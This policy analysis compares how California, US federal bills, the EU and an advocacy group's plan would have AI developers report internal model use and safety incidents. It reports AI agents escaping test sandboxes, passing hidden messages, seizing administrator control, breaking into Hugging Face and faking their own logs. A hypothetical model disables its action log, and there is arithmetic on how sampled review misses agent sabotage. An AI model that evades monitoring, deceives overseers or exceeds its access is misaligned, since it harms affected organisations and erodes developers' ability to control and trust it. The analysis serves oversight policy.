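An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models in internal use. Legislators replaced that duty with a requirement to send the state confidential summaries. This was one of thirteen changes they made to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September. Others cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

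### California's summaries of internal use

One sentence of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Because the developer sets the alternative schedule, it could file every six months, and the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable.

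The word "any" gives developers more leeway, because a company that carried out no assessment in a quarter would arguably have nothing to summarise. The company must follow its own framework, which must cover internal use, and this puts some pressure on it to carry out assessments. But a company that promises only one assessment a year could send the state one substantive summary and short notes for the other three quarters.

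The law doesn't list what a summary must contain. A company might comply by writing only, "We assessed internal use of our models this quarter and judged the catastrophic risk to be low." To do anything useful, an official would need to know which models the staff are using, what those models can do without a person's approval, how the company tested them, and what has changed since the last filing. The legislature could have required all of this with little downside. Companies keep public reports short partly because competitors and attackers read them, but that excuse is much weaker for a document that stays within the government.

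Developers file through a portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The portal's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists two kinds of confidential submission: reports of critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries of internal use. The page quotes the statute on the summaries but adds no instructions about their length or contents.

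The office must review every incident report that a developer files, but SB 53 doesn't require it to review internal-use summaries, so an official could legally leave one unread. An official with concerns about a summary could contact the company, but the statute doesn't expressly let the office demand the full assessment behind the summary, question the company's staff or order the company to change anything.

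The attorney general has more power and can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a missing or non-compliant filing. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers these summaries, because it isn't limited to published documents. But it is unclear whether the emergency office may show the attorney general a suspicious summary. The clause that lets the office pass reports to other parts of government mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not internal-use summaries. A court would probably allow the handover, since the attorney general could hardly enforce the filing duty otherwise, but the legislature should still settle the point.

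SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could keep a model built for the military out of the summaries the developer files.

California may add to these duties. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). But an executive order can't change a statute, so the limited filing duty in SB 53 remains in force until the legislature amends it.

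### Federal filings, past and proposed

The Commerce Department has collected confidential reports from AI developers before. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required them under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. The order covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections for the training run and the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun compelling the reports.

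In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have had to notify the department each quarter of any covered training planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

The 2023 scheme covered models at an earlier stage than California's does. A summary under SB 53 describes risks the company has already assessed, usually for an existing model. Under the proposed rule, officials would have heard about a model before the company trained it and could have asked the company anything. They would have learned much less about how a company was using a finished model internally, which hardly anyone was discussing in 2023.

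Section 4(g) of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have developers report to Commerce again, in a form much closer to California's. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a confidential channel. Large developers would use it to send a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months. A developer could also use it to report a catastrophic risk in any of its other models, but the bill sets no schedule for that.

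The federal text is stricter than SB 53 in several places. A developer would need the Under Secretary's agreement to file less often. The bill requires a summary of "an assessment", which suggests that the company must have carried one out each time. The Under Secretary would have to review all filings and could set their format by regulation, which could stop developers from sending a single reassuring sentence. Each day of a violation would also count separately, so the maximum penalty for one summary filed 30 days late would be $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

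The federal bill is weaker on false statements, however, because its ban applies only to the public model report. If a company lied in a confidential summary, prosecutors would have to use the general federal law against false statements to an agency and prove that the lie was knowing and wilful. SB 53 lets the state seek a civil fine, which requires less proof. The sponsors could fix this by extending the federal bill's ban to every report under section 4.

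Developers might have to file with both California and the federal government. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal substitute for its incident reports, but not for the internal-use summaries, which a different section requires. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would probably end the California filing. If Congress removed that clause to pass the bill, a company would send similar summaries to both governments every quarter, which seems a small burden for a firm with over $500 million in revenue.

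### The European model report

In the EU, the regulator receives the full report on a model, and the public receives a shortened one. Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a company must give the European AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires. A company acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report on time.

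In the confidential report, the company must explain in detail why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin it has left, and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. It must describe how it decided to release the model and include any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks.

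The samples may be the most valuable item, because an expert can use them to check whether a test measured what the company thinks it did. Suppose Heron's developer reports that Heron 2 scored 38% on its virology test. If three of the five sampled answers are correct but the grader marked them wrong because of formatting, the office has good reason to think the true score is higher. No US law routinely gives officials this evidence.

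A company must update the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if it hasn't changed the model since the last report, or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

The company has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The summary describes the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The company can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer compared with one it has already assessed. A company could argue that publication is never necessary, because the office already has the full report and can assess the risk itself. That argument is less useful than it looks,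 because laws in California and New York require most of these companies to publish a report anyway.

The office can also question companies outside the code, such as Meta. According to the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, these companies may receive more requests for information because the office will know less about how they comply.

The Commission could not punish anyone during the code's first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 and can now fine a company up to 3% of its global revenue, according to the newsletter The AI Report. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million.

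Europe's rules do less about models that stay inside a company. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the market, and the act's preamble excludes a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that don't affect customers or other people's rights. If the company later releases the model, its report to the office must describe how the company has used it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

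### Quarterly figures on automated research

All of these filings rely mainly on a company's description of its own risks. In its blueprint, released on 10 August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed that developers also report measurements of how far AI has taken over the work of building AI. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers the group's October follow-up, a framework for disclosing AI's role in developing new models.

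ARI singles out this subject because automated research could speed up progress in hacking, biology and every other risky area at once, leaving a regulator that revises its standards on a fixed cycle behind. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, so a regulator that waits will find fewer people inside the company who can explain what the systems are doing. ARI adds that it is unsettled whether automation will lead to runaway acceleration or stall. The evidence on this question is building up inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

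The timetable in ARI's blueprint is based on US securities law. Companies listed on a stock exchange file a quarterly report, the 10-Q, and a short notice, the 8-K, within four business days of certain major events. Under the blueprint, a developer would file figures on research automation every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material shift. The blueprint covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer that met both thresholds would be covered even if it had almost no sales.

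Each quarterly filing would cover four broad categories of activity, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight. For each category, the company would report the share of computing power it devoted to autonomous work and the share of the systems' outputs that a person examined. ARI wants these figures to come first because an examiner can check them against the company's records. Estimates such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaced would only supplement them, since a company could greatly alter that number by changing its assumptions.

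The review rate can tell an official a good deal. Suppose AI agents at Heron's developer write 60,000 changes to its code in a quarter, and engineers check a random 3% of them, or 1,800. If 60 of the changes contain sabotage, the chance that the sample misses every one is:

0.97^60 ≈ 0.16, or 16%

If only 10 of the changes contain sabotage, the chance that engineers open none of them rises to 0.97^10, or about 74%. An official could conclude that the company would probably notice a widespread problem but not a rare one. Even that is optimistic, because an engineer who opens a sabotaged change may not recognise it.

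A company could also report a high review rate by having people approve work they have barely read. The filing would therefore include a test of whether oversight is meaningful, which depends on conditions including:

- whether people can step in, and actually do, before the company builds an AI system's work into its wider research;
- whether the amount and speed of the work leave a supervisor able to check each distinct action properly;
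- whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- whether the review procedures give people real control over decisions that the system makes by itself.

Arithmetic can show that the second condition is not met. If Heron's developer claimed that 25 engineers reviewed all 60,000 changes over 60 working days, each engineer would have had to review 40 a day. That leaves 12 minutes per change in an eight-hour day with no breaks or other work, which might be enough time to review a small correction but not a redesign of the system that monitors the agents.

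The measures depend on definitions that ARI leaves to regulators. If an engineer approves a batch of 500 experiments with one click, the company might not count the work as autonomous. "Material" will also be hard to define. Courts have spent decades deciding which corporate events matter to a reasonable investor, and nobody has done the same for AI research. A regulator could start with a crude trigger, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of computing used for autonomous work, and revise it after a year of filings.

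Developers would publish summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category. ARI argues that this information is less commercially sensitive than the rest and more useful to the public. The distinction is sensible, since a rival could learn from the other figures how a company divides its computing between kinds of research. The share of safety tests that a person checked, by contrast, helps outsiders judge the company's safety claims without showing anyone how to build a better model.

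Officials could respond to a worrying filing by examining the company themselves or by sending in an accredited private assessor with access to its internal records. The findings could lead to tighter reporting duties for that company and new safety standards for all developers. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and missing records, but it would protect companies that corrected their own mistakes in good faith and would not penalize any developer for a truthful disclosure alone. Protecting truthful disclosure probably matters more than any fine, because lawyers who fear that a frank figure will be used against their company will look for the vaguest one the rules allow.

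### After a filing arrives

Anyone can request records from a US government agency, so an agency can promise confidentiality only if a legal exemption covers the records. California's SB 53 provides one for internal-use summaries. The state's constitution requires legislators to justify such an exemption, and the Legislature said that publishing these documents could endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident.

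Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to the filings but doesn't mention the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. That law already exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop took in food stamps. The Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A quarterly summary should meet both conditions. A requester might argue that a judgment about catastrophic risk isn't commercial information, but courts usually read "commercial" broadly. The exemption applies to requests from the public and doesn't authorize an agency to withhold records from Congress.

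In Europe, article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, keep the information it collects secure and delete it once it is no longer needed. People can request documents from EU institutions, but the Commission can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A researcher or journalist could therefore ask a court to weigh the public's interest in a model report. SB 53's flat exemption for internal-use summaries doesn't allow that.

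The FRONTIER Act would copy California's need-to-know limit on who in government may read internal-use summaries and extend it to incident reports. Neither text sets a technical standard for storing these documents. ARI asks for security that matches the sensitivity of the material, which is the right principle but doesn't specify what protections are needed. An office that holds filings from every leading developer would be an attractive target, since a thief could learn in one place which companies' models can get around their monitoring. Officials could reduce the danger by telling companies to leave out details such as server locations and the exact wording of test prompts.

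The FRONTIER Act's biggest weakness on secrecy is the number of people who could receive the filings. If 30 state attorneys general opted in, copies of each quarterly summary would be held in 31 places. The Under Secretary could set rules for sending the copies securely, but section 4 doesn't say how the states must store them or whether their own public-records laws would apply. California's exemption might not help, because it covers reports on internal use that companies submit under SB 53, not federal filings. It would be safer to let state officials read the filings on a federal system without keeping copies.

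### What the public gets back

The public sees very little of this material. California's annual summary for the legislature and governor has to cover only critical safety incidents. The attorney general must produce a similar anonymised report on warnings from employees. SB 53 does not require the state to publish even a count of the internal-use summaries it has received. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require a yearly report to Congress and the president, starting in January 2028, that covers only incidents.

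If no incident occurs, the public can't tell whether the confidential channel works. Without revealing trade secrets, a public report could state how many developers filed on time, how many chose a schedule longer than three months, how many described a model more capable than anything they had released, and how often officials asked follow-up questions. If officials never asked any, legislators would know that nobody was reading the filings closely.

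ARI's blueprint asks for more, with an annual public report that combines the developers' figures on research automation. Combining figures gives poor protection when so few companies contribute. Suppose five developers file, and the government publishes the average share of computing that they devote to autonomous research, which is 30%. A company whose own share is 10% can work out the average for its four rivals:

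(5 × 30 − 10) ÷ 4 = 35%

With only two companies reporting, each company would learn its rival's exact figure from the published numbers. The government could instead publish a range, such as "between a quarter and a half", or wait a year before releasing the numbers. Either would reveal less and still show whether automation was rising quickly.

### A model that stays inside for six months

To see how these designs differ in practice, suppose the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan are both in force by late 2028, alongside the current laws in California and Europe. Heron's invented developer would file its California and federal summaries at the end of each calendar quarter.

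In November 2028 the company plans to train Heron 3, which will use 4 × 10^26 operations, and hopes to sell it in Europe. Staff begin using the finished model on 1 February 2029. Later that month the company tests the risks of internal use. In 200 trials, Heron 3 switches off a log of its own actions six times. The company decides that staff may keep using it as long as an engineer approves each experiment the model runs.

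On Monday 16 April the company drops that condition and lets agents built on Heron 3 start experiments overnight. Autonomous work rises from 10% to 35% of its research computing. It releases the model on 1 August.

| Date | California | Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act | EU AI Office | Regulator in ARI's plan | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2028 | Nothing | Nothing | A model above the EU threshold is coming | Nothing specific | Nothing |
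| End of March 2029 | Summary of the February tests | Summary of the February tests | Nothing new | 10% autonomous computing; review rates | Summary of safety work, under ARI's plan only |
| 20 April | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing new | The rise to 35% | Nothing |
| End of June | The April change, if the company reassessed the risk | A new summary | Nothing new | Full figures for the second quarter | Summary of safety work, under ARI's plan only |
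| 1 August | The public report | The public report, with any redacted text | Full model report | The public report | The public report |

The AI Office hears about Heron 3 first, because the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the EU's computing threshold. The office then learns nothing more until the release. If the company had no plans to sell the model in Europe, the office would not have heard from it.

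The decision on 16 April changes the risk more than anything else in these six months, because it lets a model that sometimes switches off its log run experiments while the engineers are asleep. ARI's regulator would know by the end of that week. Commerce wouldn't find out until the end of June, about ten weeks later. California might not hear even then, because SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a new assessment when a company changes how it uses a model. If the company had chosen to report every six months, California would first hear of Heron 3 at the end of June, five months after staff began using it.

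How much these officials learned in March would depend on how detailed the summary was. A company could write "we tested whether the model interferes with monitoring and found the risk acceptable", or it could disclose the six failures in 200 trials. The company wouldn't have to report the failures to the state as a critical safety incident, because SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

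Until August, the public could read only the general account of internal use in the company's framework. Anthropic, for example, has published a Frontier Compliance Framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks under SB 53. A reader couldn't tell from a document of this kind that Heron 3 existed.

The February test might not appear in the public report either. SB 53 requires that report to summarise the company's assessments of a model under its framework, which must cover internal use. Read literally, this includes the test. The company would reply that legislators deliberately moved internal-use assessments out of public view, and the committee's analysis supports that reading.

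If the company decided in July to keep Heron 3 for its own use, it would never publish the August report, but California and Commerce would keep receiving their summaries.

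## Reporting safety incidents

A quarterly summary arrives too late to help officials deal with a stolen model, or with one that has broken into another company's computers. A developer must report such critical safety incidents separately, within days. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and three smaller break-ins that Anthropic disclosed the same month were early tests of these rules.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

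The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

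Only the entry on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly (2025), late changes to the bill narrowed some categories to cases of actual harm. The change makes the entry on weights nearly useless as a warning. If a thief copied Heron's weights, an injury might follow months later, caused by a copy running on computers that the developer can't see. The developer might never connect the injury to the theft, and if it did, the state would hear of the theft long after anyone could respond to it.

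New York's amended law follows California's definition closely. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the injury conditions, so a theft of weights or a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. The phrase could mean a model running on an outside server that no one can switch off, or an agent that ignored one instruction to stop.

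The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its outcome. A malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (such as laws against discrimination), or serious harm to property or the environment. A model deceiving its developer does not count if it causes none of these harms. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights.

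None of these definitions covers a dangerous ability that a developer finds in testing. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company does not have to tell California's emergency office even about a specific and substantial danger to public health from a catastrophic risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. That finding alone did not require an incident report. Most near misses are not covered either. If a user got working instructions for a pathogen from Heron 2 and then lost interest, the developer would not have to report it.

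### From discovery to review

| Law or bill | When the clock starts | Deadline | If life is at imminent risk | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Optional |
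| FRONTIER Act | Developer learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement | "As necessary" |
| H.R. 9477 (House bill of June 2026) | Developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity occurred | 7 days | Sooner, as Commerce decides | Required |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate rule | At least every four weeks, then a final report |

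When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. A company in California could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation is finished. New York prevents this. According to DWT, its clock starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Neither law specifies whose knowledge counts, which matters if an engineer notices something in May and an executive hears about it in July.

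California requires very little information in an incident report. Under the reporting section of SB 53, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, a developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. An official would also want to know whether the danger is over, who else it affects and whether anything similar has happened before. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary add such questions by regulation.

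After its review, California's office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive a version that omits what a company calls trade secrets. Other AI developers are not among the listed recipients, though they may be running the same kind of test with the same weakness.

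### The House bill on dangerous capabilities

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a broader bill on 25 June 2026. He wanted the government to have "the information needed to act quickly" when a powerful system goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9477, has one sponsor and is before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

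Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. Those developers would report:

- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive testers, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access;
- theft of weights, and attempts that had a credible chance of success;
- abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
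- evidence that a model, without prompting, can greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious consequences for security or public safety;
- near misses that only luck, or someone outside the company, prevented from becoming serious.

The near-miss rule is well designed. The developer must report an attacker who gets past Heron 2's filter and then gives up, but not one the filter blocks, because in that case the system has worked. The rule leaves out one useful case, in which three safeguards fail and a fourth holds.

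The capability rule would probably produce many more reports. Most leading models can now help with hacking, so a developer might have to file for nearly every new one. Commerce could avoid this by asking for a report only when a model reaches a new level of ability.

H.R. 9477 also has a narrower exception for tests. A developer could leave out behaviour from an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to produce it, the model was not in production, and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in deployment. Heron 3's six attempts to switch off its log might therefore be reportable under the bill, although California would exclude them.

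In return, developers would get strong protection. The public could not obtain the reports, and governments could not use the information in them to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. Governments could still use the information to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty itself, and they could pursue a case with evidence they had found independently. Lawyers would have less reason to water down a report. But an official who learned from a report that a company's test environments were unsafe might be sued over any rule meant to fix them.

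Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders and the heads of six committees within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. The maximum penalty is $2 million per day of violation, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. The bill requires no public summary.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service in May, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. Around then an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the same service to communicate, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents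 had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff connected the intrusion to the agents. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI published a statement on 21 July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's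 AI Law*.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR (2026) sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and they focused mostly on 7–13 July. Mission Local reported that the reviewers agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew.

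### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, and contacted the three affected organizations, though it had trouble reaching one of them. Its account, published on 30 July, lists no government agency among those Anthropic notified.

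In each case, a setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no access. In the most serious incident, a model took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognizing that the system was real. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This interpretation favors the company, but it fits the facts Anthropic has published.

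### Would anyone have had to report?

| Event | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | H.R. 9477 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's warnings, May to early July | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to California; arguable | Probably | Probably | Arguable |
| Anthropic's three incidents | No | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
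| Astra reaching a hacking threshold | No | No | Yes | No |

The verdicts treat each law or bill as if it had been in force and had covered the models involved.

Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He was right about three of the four categories, since there were no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local reported from METR's findings. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED read that exclusion as covering OpenAI's evaluation, but the evaluation measured hacking skill.

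California could still argue that the deception did not show materially increased catastrophic risk. It could also argue that the model was below the computing threshold, since OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used. But nobody raised the deception category in Snow's exchange with legislators, and the hearing's background paper, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), left it out of a summary of the reporting duty. The office should explain in writing why the category did not apply, because developers will treat the decision as a precedent.

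Under the FRONTIER Act, the administrator-level takeover that staff found on 5 July would probably have counted as a loss of control. The 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. A report might not have prevented the break-in, but an official could have asked why the tests had resumed. The deadline under H.R. 9477 would have been 12 July, when the break-in was under way.

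The EU's code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July. But an internal research model, which the AI Act mostly doesn't cover, did most of the damage. A commercially available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part, so OpenAI might have had to report on that model.

Anthropic's models injured no one and did not deceive Anthropic, so California's definition doesn't cover what they did. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could argue that it never lost control, because the models were attempting the task it had set. It could also invoke H.R. 9477's exception for tests, since these evaluations were designed to elicit hacking, though they were not designed to include attacks on real companies. An Anthropic manager, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that one of the models was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers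 to report incidents involving models that aren't frontier models, but doesn't require it.

Incidents can also occur during tests by outside organizations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The US laws and bills may miss such incidents because they put the duty to report on the developer, which may not know what happened in someone else's laboratory. A tester could use California's public form, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 would not protect the tester from retaliation.

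Voluntary disclosure has not fully filled these gaps. Mission Local reported that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. By then OpenAI was asking California for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Fast reports and complete ones

OpenAI published its first statement a day after making the connection to Hugging Face, and its full report 36 days later. In between, AI executives demanded more detail, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date, a dispute Fortune (2026) covered on 24 July. The full report still left gaps, which Forlini (2026) described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

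The early statement was very useful even though it gave few details. Anthropic started its search two days after reading it and found three break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. A confidential report to California or federal officials would have prompted that search only if they had passed the warning on. The laws should let officials alert other developers within days, describing the weakness without identifying the company.

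Early reports are also often wrong. By 23 July, 72 hours after OpenAI made the connection, staff believed they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 29 July they found another version still running. A developer that had reported a complete shutdown on 23 July would need to correct its report, but SB 53 makes amendments optional. A better rule would require a short notice within 72 hours, an update whenever an important fact changes, and a full account once the investigation ends. H.R. 9477 and the EU's code come closest to this.

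### Broad definitions and trivial reports

A broad definition could produce more reports than the office can review. California says OpenAI admitted 80-odd losses of control. If five developers each filed 80 reports a year, and each report took an analyst three days, the office would need 5 × 80 × 3 = 1,200 working days a year. A team of four, each working 220 days a year, has only 880.

Sorting the reports by severity would solve most of the problem. Analysts could review all 400 in 25 working days by spending half an hour on each. Studying the worst 20 for ten days each would bring the total to 225 days. But analysts might set aside serious reports. OpenAI's own on-call staff looked into the June alert and let the test continue, and an official with only a two-line description would probably have done the same.

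The events of May, June and early July looked much more serious together than separately. A short form could make this clear by recording whether the model got past a control, reached outside systems or is still running, and whether the developer has seen similar behaviour before. An engineer could complete it in a few minutes, and the answers would separate serious events from trivial ones better than a requirement that someone has already been injured.

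### Filings in California so far

California has published no figures on the reports it received in 2026, and there are none on the public page for its reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come through the portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but gave no number. He said the office had briefed developers on their SB 53 duties since the incidents. He also said it was still writing its procedures for handling such incidents, seven months after the law took effect.

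The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the report includes no incidents, readers won't know whether developers had none to report or failed to recognize them. The office could help by also publishing how many reports it received from the public and how many events it looked into and decided were not reportable, starting with the break-in at Hugging Face.

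## Government access to models before release in the United States

Developers can give officials access to a model before release so that officials can run their own tests instead of relying only on what the company chooses to write in a quarterly summary or incident report. US developers do this voluntarily, through agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, since June 2026, under an executive order that gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role.

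### What testing adds to a report

Heron 2's virology score was still rising when its developer stopped improving the prompts. If officials have only the report, they can ask the company to do more work, but if they have the model, they can do that work themselves, using questions the developer has never seen, some of them classified. They can also try to get past the safeguards and compare their success rate with the one the company published.

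Testing a model reveals little about the company that developed it, so officials would still need written reports from the company. They could run Heron 2 for a month without learning who can copy its weights or how many of its code changes an engineer reads.

Testing also takes a lot of staff and computing. Suppose officials give a model 50 attempts at each of 20 hacking tasks, and each attempt takes eight hours. The 1,000 attempts would take 8,000 hours of running time, so finishing within 30 days (720 hours) would require running 12 copies of the model continuously. Analysts would then have to read the records, because an attempt could fail because the model lacked the skill, a tool broke, or the model held back. At an hour per record, this would take six analysts the whole month. Biology tests would need another team. Developers also often adjust a model until shortly before release,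 so officials might spend the month testing a version that is never released.

### The CAISI agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

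Three companies joined the testing agreements with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 5 May 2026. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with the companies. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, which may happen in classified facilities. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts, gives regular feedback.

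By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement didn't name the models, give the number tested before release or describe any findings. It shows that companies give CAISI access to models before release, but not whether a test has ever delayed or changed a release.

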